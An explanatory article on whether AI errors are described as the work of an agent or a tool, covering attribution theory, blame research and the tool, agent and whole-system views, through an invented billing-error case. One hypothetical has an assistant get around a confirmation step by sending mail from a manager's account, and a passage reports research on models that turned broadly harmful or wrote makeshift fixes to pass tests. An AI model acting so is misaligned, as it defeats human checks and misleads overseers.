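# Blaming the AI Agent or the Tool: How the Attribution of Errors Affects Trust and Correction

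## How people explain an error, and what "agent" and "tool" mean

When something goes wrong, people look for a cause, and psychologists call the explanation they settle on an attribution. The cause of a mistake involving artificial intelligence (AI) is unusually open to disagreement, because the software may have chosen some of the steps itself. People may attribute the same mistake to the system, its user, or the firm that set it up. Psychologists, management researchers and lawyers study how these attributions affect who is blamed, whether users keep trusting the system, and whether anyone checks its work the next time.

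The subject has become more practical with the spread of AI agents, systems that go beyond answering a question to choose and carry out steps towards a goal. But Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of the term, even among the leading companies. OpenAI's definition emphasizes independent work on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's is based on whether a language model directs its own process and use of other software.

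### One error, three descriptions

Take an invented case. A small printing firm uses an AI assistant for its billing. The accounts clerk types "send Harlow the March invoice". The customer list holds two Harlows, and the assistant picks the first. An invoice meant for Harlow & Sons goes to Harlow Ltd, a competitor, which can now see what its rival pays. The firm could record this in at least three ways:

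- In agent wording, the AI is the one who acted: "The assistant sent the invoice to the wrong customer."
- In tool wording, a person acted and the AI was the instrument: "The clerk, using the assistant, sent the invoice to the wrong customer."
- As a chain of causes: "The customer list held two similar names. In January the office manager had switched off the step that asks for confirmation before an email goes out. The clerk gave only a surname, the assistant took the first match, and nobody looked at the address."

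All of these are true. Agent wording leaves out the clerk, and tool wording obscures that the software made the choice. The chain includes both, but it is much longer and names no single culprit.

### Grammar, role and real decisions

The first two sentences differ in grammar, and the clerk could swap one for the other without changing the software. "Agent versus tool" can also refer to a role label, meaning the position an organisation gives an AI system, or to how much the system actually decides. Writers often don't distinguish between these meanings.

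*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an "AI employee" called Heath Ledger, which handles incoming invoices at a mid-sized firm. It has a job title, a job description and monthly performance reviews, though the underlying technology is often the same as in an agent that a worker operates directly. Of the 1,261 human resources and finance managers surveyed, 31% said that their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said that their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. In an interview for HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles said this might matter because someone who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks "I made a mistake", but someone who calls the spreadsheet Steve may come to think that Steve made it.

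Developers choose how much the system decides. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They grade it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. As an operator, the clerk would choose the address herself and ask the assistant for help with the text. As an approver, she would see the finished email and have to approve it before it was sent. As an observer, she would watch the assistant send it. The same model could run at any of these levels. Feng and co-authors distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

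A system's label can therefore differ from its actual autonomy. Heath Ledger has a place on the org chart but cannot release a payment until a human manager signs off, while a nameless script may send a thousand invoices overnight. In practice, label and autonomy tend to vary together, which makes field evidence hard to interpret. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), a study of designers and developers, reports that people who framed a language model as a tool also kept the final decision, limited the model's tasks and reviewed its output. If such teams catch more errors, the reason may be the review rather than the label. Only an experiment that changes the label alone can separate the two effects.

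People also judge by what they believe about a system, and those beliefs may be wrong. Perceived autonomy is how far they think the system chose its own action, free of instruction and constraint. Users at work mostly have to guess this, but a researcher can tell participants in an experiment. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, wrote versions of a story in which a user dictates both the goal and the means, only the goal, or neither. Judgements of cause and blame changed once the AI chose the means.

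(Engineers have yet another use for the word "tool": a function that an agent can call, such as a web search. In that sense the billing assistant is the agent and the email program is its tool.)

### Why comparisons with humans are a different matter

Much of the literature compares an AI with a human who does the same thing. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that people blamed whoever broke a norm more than whoever kept to it, and did so about equally for humans and machines. But Carro and Lagnado list studies in which people blamed the machine more than the human, less, or about the same, depending on the setting.

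Such studies are useful for showing how people treat a machine actor beside a human one, but they don't test how people treat the same machine when it is presented as somebody's tool. The human in the comparison also differs from the machine in having a salary, a legal identity, and the ability to learn from a reprimand. Wiles and colleagues used the labels AI tool, AI employee, and human employee in one experiment, and could reject the idea that managers oversee an AI employee's work as they oversee a human's.

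It also matters whom people are judging, because a finding about blame for the AI would not show how they judge the person working with it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) examines judgements of that person, and warns employers that merely pairing an employee with an AI can lead others to hold the employee mainly responsible.

### Weiner: will it happen again?

Much of the research on system errors borrows its theory from the psychologist Bernard Weiner. In *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, Weiner (1985) sorted the causes that people give for success and failure by three properties. Locus is whether the cause lies inside the person who acted or in the surroundings, stability is whether it is likely to last, and controllability is whether someone could have chosen to change it. A student who blames a failed exam on lack of talent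 names a cause that is internal, stable and uncontrollable. Laziness is also internal and often stable, but people tend to think the student could do something about it.

Whether a software flaw counts as an internal or external cause depends on who is treated as the actor. In agent wording, the assistant is the actor, so a flaw in how it searches the customer list is an internal cause. In tool wording, the clerk is the actor, and the same flaw is an external cause, like a sticking key on a keyboard. The table below treats the assistant as the actor.

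| Explanation of the invoice error | Locus | Stability | Controllability | What people would expect next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant always takes the first match | Internal | Stable | The supplier could change it | The same error with the next pair of similar names |
| A brief fault garbled one search | Internal | Unstable | Nobody could | Probably no repeat |
| The customer list is full of near-duplicates | External | Stable until someone cleans it | The firm could | More errors, whichever assistant it uses |
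| The clerk was rushing at the end of the month | External | Unstable | The clerk could, in part | Probably no repeat |

The last column depends on stability, not locus. Weiner disagreed on this point with earlier theorists, chiefly Julian Rotter. People usually expect their wins or losses to continue in a game of skill, but often do not in a game of chance. Rotter attributed this difference to locus, because skill is in the player and luck is not. Weiner objected that skill also lasts and luck does not, so the comparison could not separate the effect of locus from that of stability. He concluded that stability was the explanation, and that people are more certain an outcome will happen again if they attribute it to a lasting cause.

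One of his examples, from work by Folkes, resembles the invoice case. Customers who traced a faulty product to a bad company expected more trouble and wanted their money back, while those who traced it to a bad shipment preferred an exchange.

Weiner conceded that no single study behind the principle was definitive and based his case on the agreement among them. Many of the studies asked students to explain results on puzzles, tests or hypothetical tasks, which differ from work in an accounts office. His later review, *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, called the main findings "definitively replicable", though he was assessing his own theory.

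If he is right, whether people who blame the assistant expect it to repeat the error depends on whether they think the cause is lasting or temporary. Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, applied this idea to computer systems. Earlier researchers had found that people see a machine's faults as more lasting than a human's because they assume machines cannot learn from their mistakes. Candrian and Scherer tested whether calling a system "AI" rather than an "algorithm" weakens that assumption, so their study compared two names for a system and not an agent with a tool.

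Moral judgments about an error depend mostly on controllability. *Those who ignore the past are doomed…to be heartless* illustrates this with the contrast between "sin" and "sickness", which both lie within the person, though only sin reflects a choice. Controllability also affects how people feel about their own failures. *Technology, attributions, and emotions in post-secondary education*, which applies Weiner's scheme to students' computer problems, links guilt to failures that a person could have controlled and shame to internal causes that the person could not control. A clerk who knows that she could have read the address might therefore feel guilty.

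### The path to blame

Blame is a moral judgement that someone or something is at fault for a harm. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) distinguish it from anger, which can be about the weather, and from the judgement that an act was wrong, which is about the act rather than whoever did it. People also expect the blamer to have grounds. In conversation, they will accept "It's just wrong" but not "he deserves blame, but I can't tell you why".

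In their path model, people normally look for those grounds in a set order. They notice that an event has broken a norm, then ask whether an agent (here, any person or group that could be blamed) caused it. If none did, they may be upset, but they have nobody to blame. If an agent did cause it, they ask whether the agent acted intentionally. If so, they consider the agent's reasons, and good reasons reduce the blame. Otherwise, they blame the agent only if it had both an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so, meaning that it could foresee the event and do something to stop it.

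Nobody meant to write to the wrong Harlow, so the invoice error goes down the unintentional path. The clerk's job obliged her to bill the right customer, and she could have prevented the error if the address was on her screen. The office manager switched off the confirmation step, and people generally hold those higher up to stronger obligations. The assistant could perhaps have asked which Harlow she meant, but it is much less clear whether it was morally obliged to. Malle and colleagues derive obligations from things like roles and relationships, and they restrict blame to agents that can understand norms and adjust their behaviour to them.

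The model also suggests where each meaning of "agent versus tool" could matter. Grammar presents the assistant or the clerk as the cause. Real autonomy affects capacity, since a system that only follows instructions has little chance to prevent anything. A job title may suggest an obligation. Applying the model to AI is an extrapolation, since Malle and colleagues built it for human conduct, and they acknowledge that direct evidence on obligation is sparse even there. The model does seem to transfer, at least to the people around the machine. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors four stories of accidental harm involving AI, and found that the model's factors reliably predicted the relative fault of the victim, the user and the deploying company in the jurors' judgments.

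Stuart and Kneer (2021) note in *Guilty Artificial Minds* that philosophers consider it absurd to blame a robot, but that ordinary people sometimes do.

### How much mind people see in a machine

One possible reason is that people see something like a mind in the software. Research on mind perception goes back to a survey in which Gray and colleagues asked people about the mental abilities of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. The answers could be summarized by two dimensions. Agency is how far something seems able to make plans and carry them out, and experience is how far it seems to have sensations and emotions. Agency in this sense is the observer's impression, not a measure of what the software can do.

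Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had 975 Americans rate 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems. Participants rated the AI systems low to moderate on agency and very low on experience, and rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Moral responsibility ratings did not simply follow agency ratings. Among the AI systems, Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, rated highest on agency, but a self-driving Tesla rated highest on moral responsibility, at about the level of a chimpanzee. The danger of physical harm may be part of the reason.

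When the cause of a failure is uncertain, people who see more agency in a machine can even be less inclined to consider it the cause. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) had 48 people play a money game with a human, a robot and a computer, and arranged for them to earn less than they had been led to expect. Players who saw more agency in the robot afterwards considered it less of a cause, while those who saw more experience in it held it more responsible. Neither pattern appeared with the computer. These are correlations in a small sample, but they are a good reason to measure cause and responsibility separately.

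### Cause, blame, accountability, liability

The assistant can be a cause of the invoice error without being to blame for it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which compares the models of Weiner, Malle and the psychologist Kelly Shaver, points out that an excuse can also reduce blame without reducing responsibility. For example, the clerk may be less to blame if she was covering for two absent colleagues, but she is still responsible for the invoice.

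Accountability means having to answer for an outcome and bear its consequences. A firm can assign it in advance, before any error occurs. It can also fall on someone who decided very little. Lee (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, some of whom had to explain an AI system's decisions to the people affected by them. These workers were still accountable even though authority had moved to the system. Wiles and colleagues describe a different mismatch, an "accountability wedge". Managers may come to feel that an AI employee is responsible, but nobody can discipline it or dock its pay, so the consequences still fall on people.

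Legal liability is narrower still. Nguyen and colleagues explain that under American tort law an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant, bear fault or pay compensation. A negligence claim generally requires a duty, a breach of that duty, a factual and legally sufficient link between the breach and the injury, and damages. If Harlow Ltd deletes the stray invoice unread, Harlow & Sons may still blame the printer but would struggle to show damages.

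### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that a system will perform, and reliance is acting on its output. A clerk with forty invoices to send by five o'clock may rely on an assistant that she does not trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability. With calibrated trust, the clerk might send routine invoices unchecked but check every invoice for a customer whose name resembles another's.

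Trust can be too high or too low. People show algorithm aversion when they lose confidence in an automated adviser faster than in a human one after the same error. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after experiments in which people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to bet on it, even when it had outperformed the human alternative. Candrian and Scherer link it to the expectation that automation should be nearly perfect. Because it is defined by comparing machines with humans, the caution about such comparisons applies here too.

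Automation bias is accepting automated output without enough checking. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s. In a simulated flight task they published with Mark Burdick in 1999, people using an imperfect automated aid missed events it failed to flag and followed some of its wrong instructions. The same concern now extends to AI agents. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) sorts a large collection of workplace risk scenarios, of which 17% describe workers who stop questioning or checking what an agent produces, while 0.7% describe an agent making something up. These percentages do not show how often either problem occurs at work.

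The same clerk can go from one to the other. She may approve the assistant's emails without checking them for months, then go back to typing every invoice by hand after one mistake involving Harlow.

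## Three views on how to describe an AI system's mistake

The printing firm could truthfully record the Harlow invoice in agent wording, in tool wording or as a chain of causes. Philosophers, safety researchers and AI developers disagree about which kind of description people should prefer. Most were arguing about what AI is, or who should answer for it, rather than about error reports, but their arguments have fairly direct consequences for how a firm writes up a mistake.

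### The tool view: people act, and AI is what they act with

An AI system cannot lose its job, pay compensation or make amends. People who hold the tool view conclude that making the AI the subject of a sentence about an error draws attention away from the people who can answer for it.

In *AI is not an agent*, published on the website of the Oxford Internet Institute, where she is a visiting fellow, Margaryan (2025) defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on its own conduct. She argues that machines currently cannot do these things, so when someone uses AI to reach a goal, the person is the only agent involved. She rejects treating AI as a competitor because this takes agency from people and gives it to machines or, as she says following the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, to those who design and control them. She also rejects treating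 AI as a collaborator because this puts a person and an artefact on the same footing, though only the person is capable of moral responsibility.

By that reasoning, "the assistant sent the invoice" benefits the supplier, because it leaves out the supplier, who decided how the assistant would handle two matching names.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) also deny that current systems have genuine agency or autonomy. They argue, in part, that these systems operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives and do not truly pursue goals in their environment. Their claim concerns AI as of early 2025 and would weaken if later systems set more of their own goals.

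The philosopher of technology Jan Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, focuses more on vocabulary. People say that machines "learn", that chatbots "hallucinate", and that software can be a companion, an assistant or a carer. He grants that people have always named their cars and talked to their pets, but he thinks that seriously ascribing human properties to tools is fairly new. People don't usually call an industrial machine "strong", although it can lift far more than a person. The editors add in their introduction to his article that the more people humanise these systems, the more easily their creators can dodge responsibility. On this account, the printing firm went wrong when it started calling its billing software an assistant, before anyone wrote a report.

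Software developers have a more practical version of the dispute. In October 2026 Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, argued that language models are automation, not tools, because nobody can wield them. Huahai (2026), in *AI Is a Tool. Using It Well Takes Skill*, replied that a tool can contain automation. A compiler translates code and a spreadsheet recalculates without anyone directing each step, yet people still choose the inputs, look at the results and decide what to do next. In his view, unpredictability makes a language model a worse tool, but still a tool. He also counts recognising and correcting mistakes among the skills of using any tool, so a bad result depends partly on how somebody used it.

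The tool view still has two difficulties. First, Huahai's example is a programmer who questions the model's explanation, inspects the source code, tests the proposed change and perhaps rejects it, but someone who gives an agent a job in the evening and reads the result in the morning does very little of this. Second, Margaryan's thesis is partly an aim, since she holds that AI *should* remain under firm human control. If a firm has given up that control, calling the system a tool describes how it should be used rather than how it is used.

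The other difficulty is deciding which person to name. Margaryan and Wasserziehr want to keep attention on designers and owners. But ordinary tool wording, such as "the clerk, using the assistant, sent the invoice", names the clerk, who had the least say in how the software worked.

### The agent view: the system chose, and the description should say so

Margaryan wrote her essay to dispute a remark by the historian Yuval Noah Harari. She quotes him as telling *The Daily Show* that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent", and calling it the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. He repeated the point at Davos in January 2026, saying that a person decides whether to use a knife on a salad or on a victim, whereas AI is a knife that can decide for itself, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). Harari was warning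 political leaders, and he asked them whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons. He was not proposing a way to write up errors, but his contrast applies to them because tool wording implies that the clerk chose Harlow Ltd, which she never did.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a more careful case for crediting machines with what they do. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay that first appeared in the 1990s, Dennett (2020) argues that IBM's computer Deep Blue itself beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. The computer's designers had not found the winning moves and would not have dared to play some of them. In his view, they deserve congratulations as Kasparov's teachers do when Kasparov wins.

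Dennett did not think this made Deep Blue morally responsible. He thought responsibility requires at least beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires, and he saw little sign of them in a chess computer. So a person can consistently say that the machine did it but is not to blame. In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List compares AI systems to corporations, which also pursue goals without being human, and tentatively argues that an AI system might qualify as a responsible agent under certain conditions.

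Agent wording also has a defence that does not depend on what machines are really like. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move:

- From the physical stance, one works forward from the state of the circuits using the laws of nature. This is possible in principle but hopeless in practice.
- From the design stance, one follows the program and assumes that every part does its job.
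- From the intentional stance, one asks what a rational player with the computer's goals and information would do, and expects that move.

Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict from the design. A human opponent's best hope was to treat the program as a rational player. Dennett considered the choice of stance pragmatic and thought people could switch between stances at will. He did not claim that the program truly had beliefs or desires.

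This matters for an agent that works towards a goal over many steps. Suppose the printing firm tells its assistant to get every invoice out by five o'clock, a confirmation step blocks one of them, and the assistant sends it from the office manager's email account. The firm learns little from the description "The clerk, using the assistant, sent an email from the manager's account". From "The assistant went around the check to meet the deadline", it learns to expect the same wherever a check and a deadline conflict, and to look for other checks the assistant has avoided.

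The Harlow error fits Dennett's argument less well. Anyone who expected the assistant to do the sensible thing would have predicted an invoice to the right Harlow. The design stance gives the useful prediction, which is that the assistant takes the first match. Dennett acknowledged that predictions based on a system's rationality fail where its design has weaknesses, and he held that only the physical stance can predict an outright malfunction. He suggested the intentional stance for the computer's opponent, the design stance for whoever redesigns it and the physical stance for whoever repairs it. People who correct errors are mostly redesigning or repairing, so his argument supports agent wording best when a system has competently pursued the wrong thing.

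Some developers think that a human-like description also helps with redesign. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by the researchers' employer, Anthropic, describes how a language model learns to simulate many kinds of character by learning to predict text. Further training then refines one of these, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. To predict what a piece of training will do, the three researchers ask what sort of character would respond the way the model is being trained to.

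Their main example is models that learned to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests and, unexpectedly, also began to express a desire to harm humans. Nothing about insecure code explains this if the model is only a tool for writing code. It makes more sense if the training made the Assistant more like a person who would plant security holes in a customer's program. The same reasoning explains why it helped when researchers reworded the requests so that the user openly asked for insecure code. The same answers then no longer implied malice, and the model did not become broadly harmful. "Developers trained the tool on bad code" would also be true, but that description probably would not have led anyone to the remedy.

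In a similar example, Anthropic's experiments on emotion concepts suggest that a model may write fewer makeshift fixes if it learns in training not to associate failing software tests with desperation. Anthropic advises reasoning about a model as if it had emotions, but does not assume that the model feels anything.

These results are good evidence that psychological descriptions can be useful to people who train models. They are weaker evidence that such descriptions help the clerk, who cannot retrain anything and only needs to know when to check an address. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their account is. They apply human terms to the Assistant as a character, but are warier of ascribing beliefs or goals to the underlying model. Someone who holds the tool view would note that Anthropic sells AI assistants and so has something to gain when people say "the assistant did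 it". However, all of these remedies leave the developer responsible for correcting mistakes.

### The whole-system view: no single name explains the error

Car makers once used their own form of tool wording. In the 1960s they attributed crashes to reckless drivers, and their safety slogan was "engineering, education, and enforcement". Education and enforcement were for drivers, and engineering meant the design of roads. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Ralph Nader objected that this left out the car. Whatever causes a crash, passengers are injured in a second collision, when they hit the inside of the vehicle, and seatbelts could make that collision much less harmful.

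In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply safety science, the study of disasters in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, to AI. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for a model's performance.) They argue that accidents come from a combination of factors and may have no single root cause. Some happen even though every part works as designed.

The invoice error is an example. The search returned a match, the email program delivered to the address it received, the clerk gave an ordinary instruction, and the office manager was entitled to change the settings. Replacing the clerk or the assistant might help, but the next clerk would still have two Harlows on the list and no confirmation step.

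An investigator who stops at the first faulty part can miss the more important question. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman showed that a rubber seal failed in the cold. Engineers had already warned about this, and Kroll and colleagues think the deeper question is why the warnings did not stop the launch. Their AI example is a program that allocated extra care to high-risk patients. Its developers used past spending on each patient as a measure of illness. Less had been spent on Black patients who were equally sick, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that this measure concealed it. Neither "the algorithm discriminated" nor "the hospital discriminated, using an algorithm" mentions the decision to measure illness by spending, which somebody had to change.

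Their sharpest criticism is of blaming the nearest human. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. A human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim. Kroll and colleagues expect that if a hospital chatbot recommends medicines that should not be taken together, people will likewise blame the nurse whose job was to catch the mistake.

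Companies can also use tool wording in their own defence. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit that families of deceased patients filed in 2023 against the insurer UnitedHealth Group. The families allege that an algorithm, nH Predict, denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew the algorithm had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. Killoran and Park also cite a news report that blamed an AI coding bot for outages at Amazon's cloud service, while Amazon blamed user error. Either company may be right about the facts, but these cases suggest that tool wording does not reliably expose the powerful, since a firm can use it to direct attention to a reviewer or an engineer.

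Killoran and Park agree with the tool view that AI cannot be responsible, because it lacks intention, moral understanding and the ability to make amends. They also warn that institutions can hide behind "the algorithm made the decision". Their disagreement is with scholars who dismiss public anger at AI as scapegoating. They treat such blame as a signal of where something has failed, and sort it into three kinds:

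- *Ignorance*: people say that they don't know how the system works. The likely failure is a lack of transparency or explanation.
- *Diminished control*: people say that they could not change what the system decided. The likely failure is that its design, or the way an institution uses it, has taken authority from them.
- *Condemnation*: people say that nobody should ever have allowed this to happen. The system has violated a shared norm, and a technical fix alone will not be enough.

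If the clerk complained that she had no chance to stop the email, the firm should look at who switched off the confirmation step, and why. Naming the AI would then start an inquiry, and would end one only if the firm took the complaint as its answer. The two writers therefore do not share the strict view that naming any culprit is a mistake. They are writing an opinion article, and do not test whether institutions that use blame as a reason to investigate find more causes.

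One objection to the whole-system view is that if everyone contributed to a mistake, nobody has to answer for it. Killoran and Park see this danger in the insurance case, where responsibility could be spread among developers, administrators and automated processes. Kroll and colleagues reply that organisations with strong safety records share responsibility for safety widely but assign accountability for decisions clearly. These organisations investigate failures mainly to improve the system, a practice known as blameless review. The office manager would still have to explain why she switched off the confirmation step, even if nobody punished her for it. Cost is a more practical problem, because a small printing firm cannot investigate every stray email as thoroughly as an air crash and has to stop tracing causes at some point.

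Kroll and colleagues also disagree with the agent view about what to fix. They deny that a safer component is enough to make a system safe, though they do not dismiss work on better models. For example, an assistant that always asked "Which Harlow?" would prevent few mistakes if busy clerks had learned to click the first answer.

### What each view predicts

None of these writers argues that present AI systems deserve moral blame. Much of their disagreement is about whether the way a mistake is described changes whom people blame, how far they trust the system, and what they do about the next error. Experiments can test these questions. Nobody in the debate gives a full list of predictions, so those in the table are inferred from the arguments. The row on reporting is the most speculative, because only Kroll and colleagues say much about why people withhold bad news.

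| | If the tool view is right | If the agent view is right | If the whole-system view is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blame** | Agent wording moves blame from makers, managers and users to the AI, and tool wording moves it back | People can say that the AI acted and still hold humans responsible | Each wording concentrates blame on whoever it names, and tool wording mostly burdens the nearest user |
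| **Trust** | Agent wording makes people expect judgement that the system lacks, so they trust it too much | People who know that the system chooses its own steps predict its errors better, so their trust is better calibrated | Trust is calibrated only when people know the conditions behind an error and whether anyone has changed them |
| **Correction** | People check a tool's output more carefully because they regard it as their own work | Agent wording helps people find and change the behaviour that caused the error | Changing settings, data and procedures prevents more repeats than changing the label |
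| **Reporting** | Reports that name a responsible person are more likely to get a response | People report more readily when they can say what the AI did without accusing themselves or a colleague | People report more when they expect no punishment for honest error, whichever wording the form uses |

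## Does the AI take blame away from people?

The tool view predicts that a sentence such as "the assistant sent the invoice" moves blame from people to the AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human, raises the same worry about self-driving car crashes.

To test whether AI takes blame away from people, researchers have changed either the words that describe an error or the facts about who chose the harmful act. Changing the words has had small and inconsistent effects on how people blame an AI and the company behind it, while changing who made the choice has had much larger effects. In both kinds of experiment, people still blamed the humans involved to some degree.

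### How a verb can shift blame

The best evidence on wording comes from a study that didn't involve AI. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) had 236 Stanford students read about a restaurant fire. Mrs Smith stands up after dinner, her napkin lands on a candle, and the flames spread to the tablecloth and the carpet. About half read that "she toppled the candle" and ignited the tablecloth, while the others read that "the candle toppled" and the tablecloth ignited. Both versions used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives and described the same damage.

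Students who read that Mrs Smith toppled the candle blamed her more (4.8 versus 4.0 on a seven-point scale). They also wanted her to pay more of the restaurant's $1,500 costs (an average of $935 versus $689).

In a second experiment, students also learned how much blame an independent panel had assigned to her. The panel's opinion made the bigger difference. The average payment was $426 when the panel blamed her little and $974 when it blamed her a lot, but the choice of verbs still added $153.

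Wording affected blame even among people who had seen the event. Fausey and Boroditsky asked 589 people about the 2004 Super Bowl show, in which Justin Timberlake's last dance move exposed Janet Jackson's breast on television. Those who read that he "tore part of the bodice" gave him 39% of the blame, and those who read that "part of the bodice tore" gave him 30%. The gap was similar whether or not they had watched the video.

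Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the candle experiments with a large American sample and got the same results. Among Croatian students reading in Croatian, the verbs had a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment. The effect is fairly well established in English but may not hold in every language.

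Court records show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Fausey and Boroditsky looked at trials at London's central criminal court between 1674 and 1913. Where the record contained "broke it", 76% of cases ended in a guilty verdict, against 70% for "it broke". The verb may have influenced the jury, or people may have said "broke it" when the defendant had obviously done it. A later experiment, reported in *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, supports the second explanation. Participants watched an event and described it in their own words, and those who thought the act was intentional were more likely to choose wording that identified someone as doing it. The wording of an incident report may likewise reflect what its writer had already concluded.

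The candle experiments also don't test what happens when one culprit replaces another, which is the comparison that matters most for AI. They compare a sentence that names a culprit with one that doesn't, like "the clerk sent the invoice to the wrong customer" and "the invoice went to the wrong customer". In the Super Bowl experiment, nearly all the blame removed from Timberlake went to chance, and the wording did not change how much people blamed Jackson. Agent wording puts the AI in the clerk's place. Readers might then blame the AI, or they might still look for a person to blame.

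### "Dr. A.I." made an error

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested this question at the University of South Carolina. The final sample of 122 students read about a language model called Dr. A.I. that recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. They then rated how responsible the AI, the company that made it and the patients were, from 1 to 100. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to comparing agent wording with tool wording for the same system and the same harm.

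| Part of the story | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Dr. A.I. attracts attention after the company releases it | The company attracts attention after creating Dr. A.I. |
| How it works | It "tried to provide" accurate advice, using what it "knew" about users | It "was designed to provide" accurate advice, using the company's data about users |
| Failure | It "made an error when it recommended" the cure | The recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. |
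| Consequences | Several people go to hospital, one dies, and families prepare to sue the company | The same |

Petersen and Almor predicted that the agent version would lead people to assign more responsibility to the AI and less to the company. They expected the strongest effect among people with little experience of AI, who have no clear idea how such software works and might adopt whatever picture the wording suggests.

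The paper reports that the results confirmed these predictions, but the average responsibility ratings barely differed between the versions. The AI averaged 49.9 in the agent version and 49.1 in the instrument version. The company averaged 72.1 and 69.3, so readers of the agent version held it slightly more responsible, the opposite of the prediction. The medians were almost identical too.

Petersen and Almor object that averages are not very informative here, because many students answered 0, 50 or 100. They used a statistical model suited to such data that also included each student's experience with AI. In that model, less experienced students held the AI more responsible after reading the agent version, but more experienced students did not. The evidence for this interaction is modest (p = 0.032, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in a hundred).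 Experience by itself predicted the ratings better. The least experienced quarter of students gave the AI an average rating of 60, compared with 34 from the most experienced quarter.

The result for the company is harder to accept. Petersen and Almor conclude that all participants held the company less responsible in the agent version, with the largest drop among experienced participants. But in their model, the effect of wording and its interaction with experience have opposite signs. This normally means that the effect weakens or reverses as experience grows, so the model is poor support for their conclusion.

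The two stories differ in content as well as grammar. Only the agent version calls the recommendation an error and says that the AI "tries" and "knows" things. A student might hold Dr. A.I. more responsible just because the story says it got something wrong. The instrument version doesn't fully present Dr. A.I. as a tool, because nobody in it uses Dr. A.I. to do anything. A fairer test would compare "Dr. A.I. made an error when it recommended the cure" with "The company made an error when it used Dr. A.I. to recommend the cure".

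Most participants were first- or second-year students, and they rated their experience with AI at only 20 out of 100 on average. The "experienced" ones were therefore not experts, so the study cannot show how an accounts office that uses an AI assistant every day would react.

Petersen's later dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought* (2025), reports that agent wording can raise an AI's perceived responsibility for good outcomes as well as bad ones. He also tracked readers' eye movements and found that agent wording made verbs that normally need a living subject easier to process when the subject was an AI. Wording may therefore change how people picture an AI without much changing whom they blame.

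A study at Vanderbilt University, *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, found that describing an AI in human-like or mechanical terms made no significant difference to how much people blamed it. Participants read a scenario in which an adviser on a healthcare platform gave incorrect medical advice and a user lost money. For some the adviser was an AI described in human-like terms, for some an AI described in mechanical terms, and for others a human. Participants blamed the human less than the AI. A small effect of wording could still exist, and "human-like or mechanical" is not quite the same contrast as "agent or tool".

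In the Vanderbilt study, participants who saw deeper human qualities in the AI tended to blame the platform less, a correlation that fits the concern behind the tool view. But this correlation involves what people believed about the AI, and the choice of words did not reliably produce that belief.

Limited evidence supports the prediction that describing AI as an agent moves blame from companies to machines. If the effect exists, it is probably small and may occur only among people who know little about AI.

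### Who chose to rob the bank?

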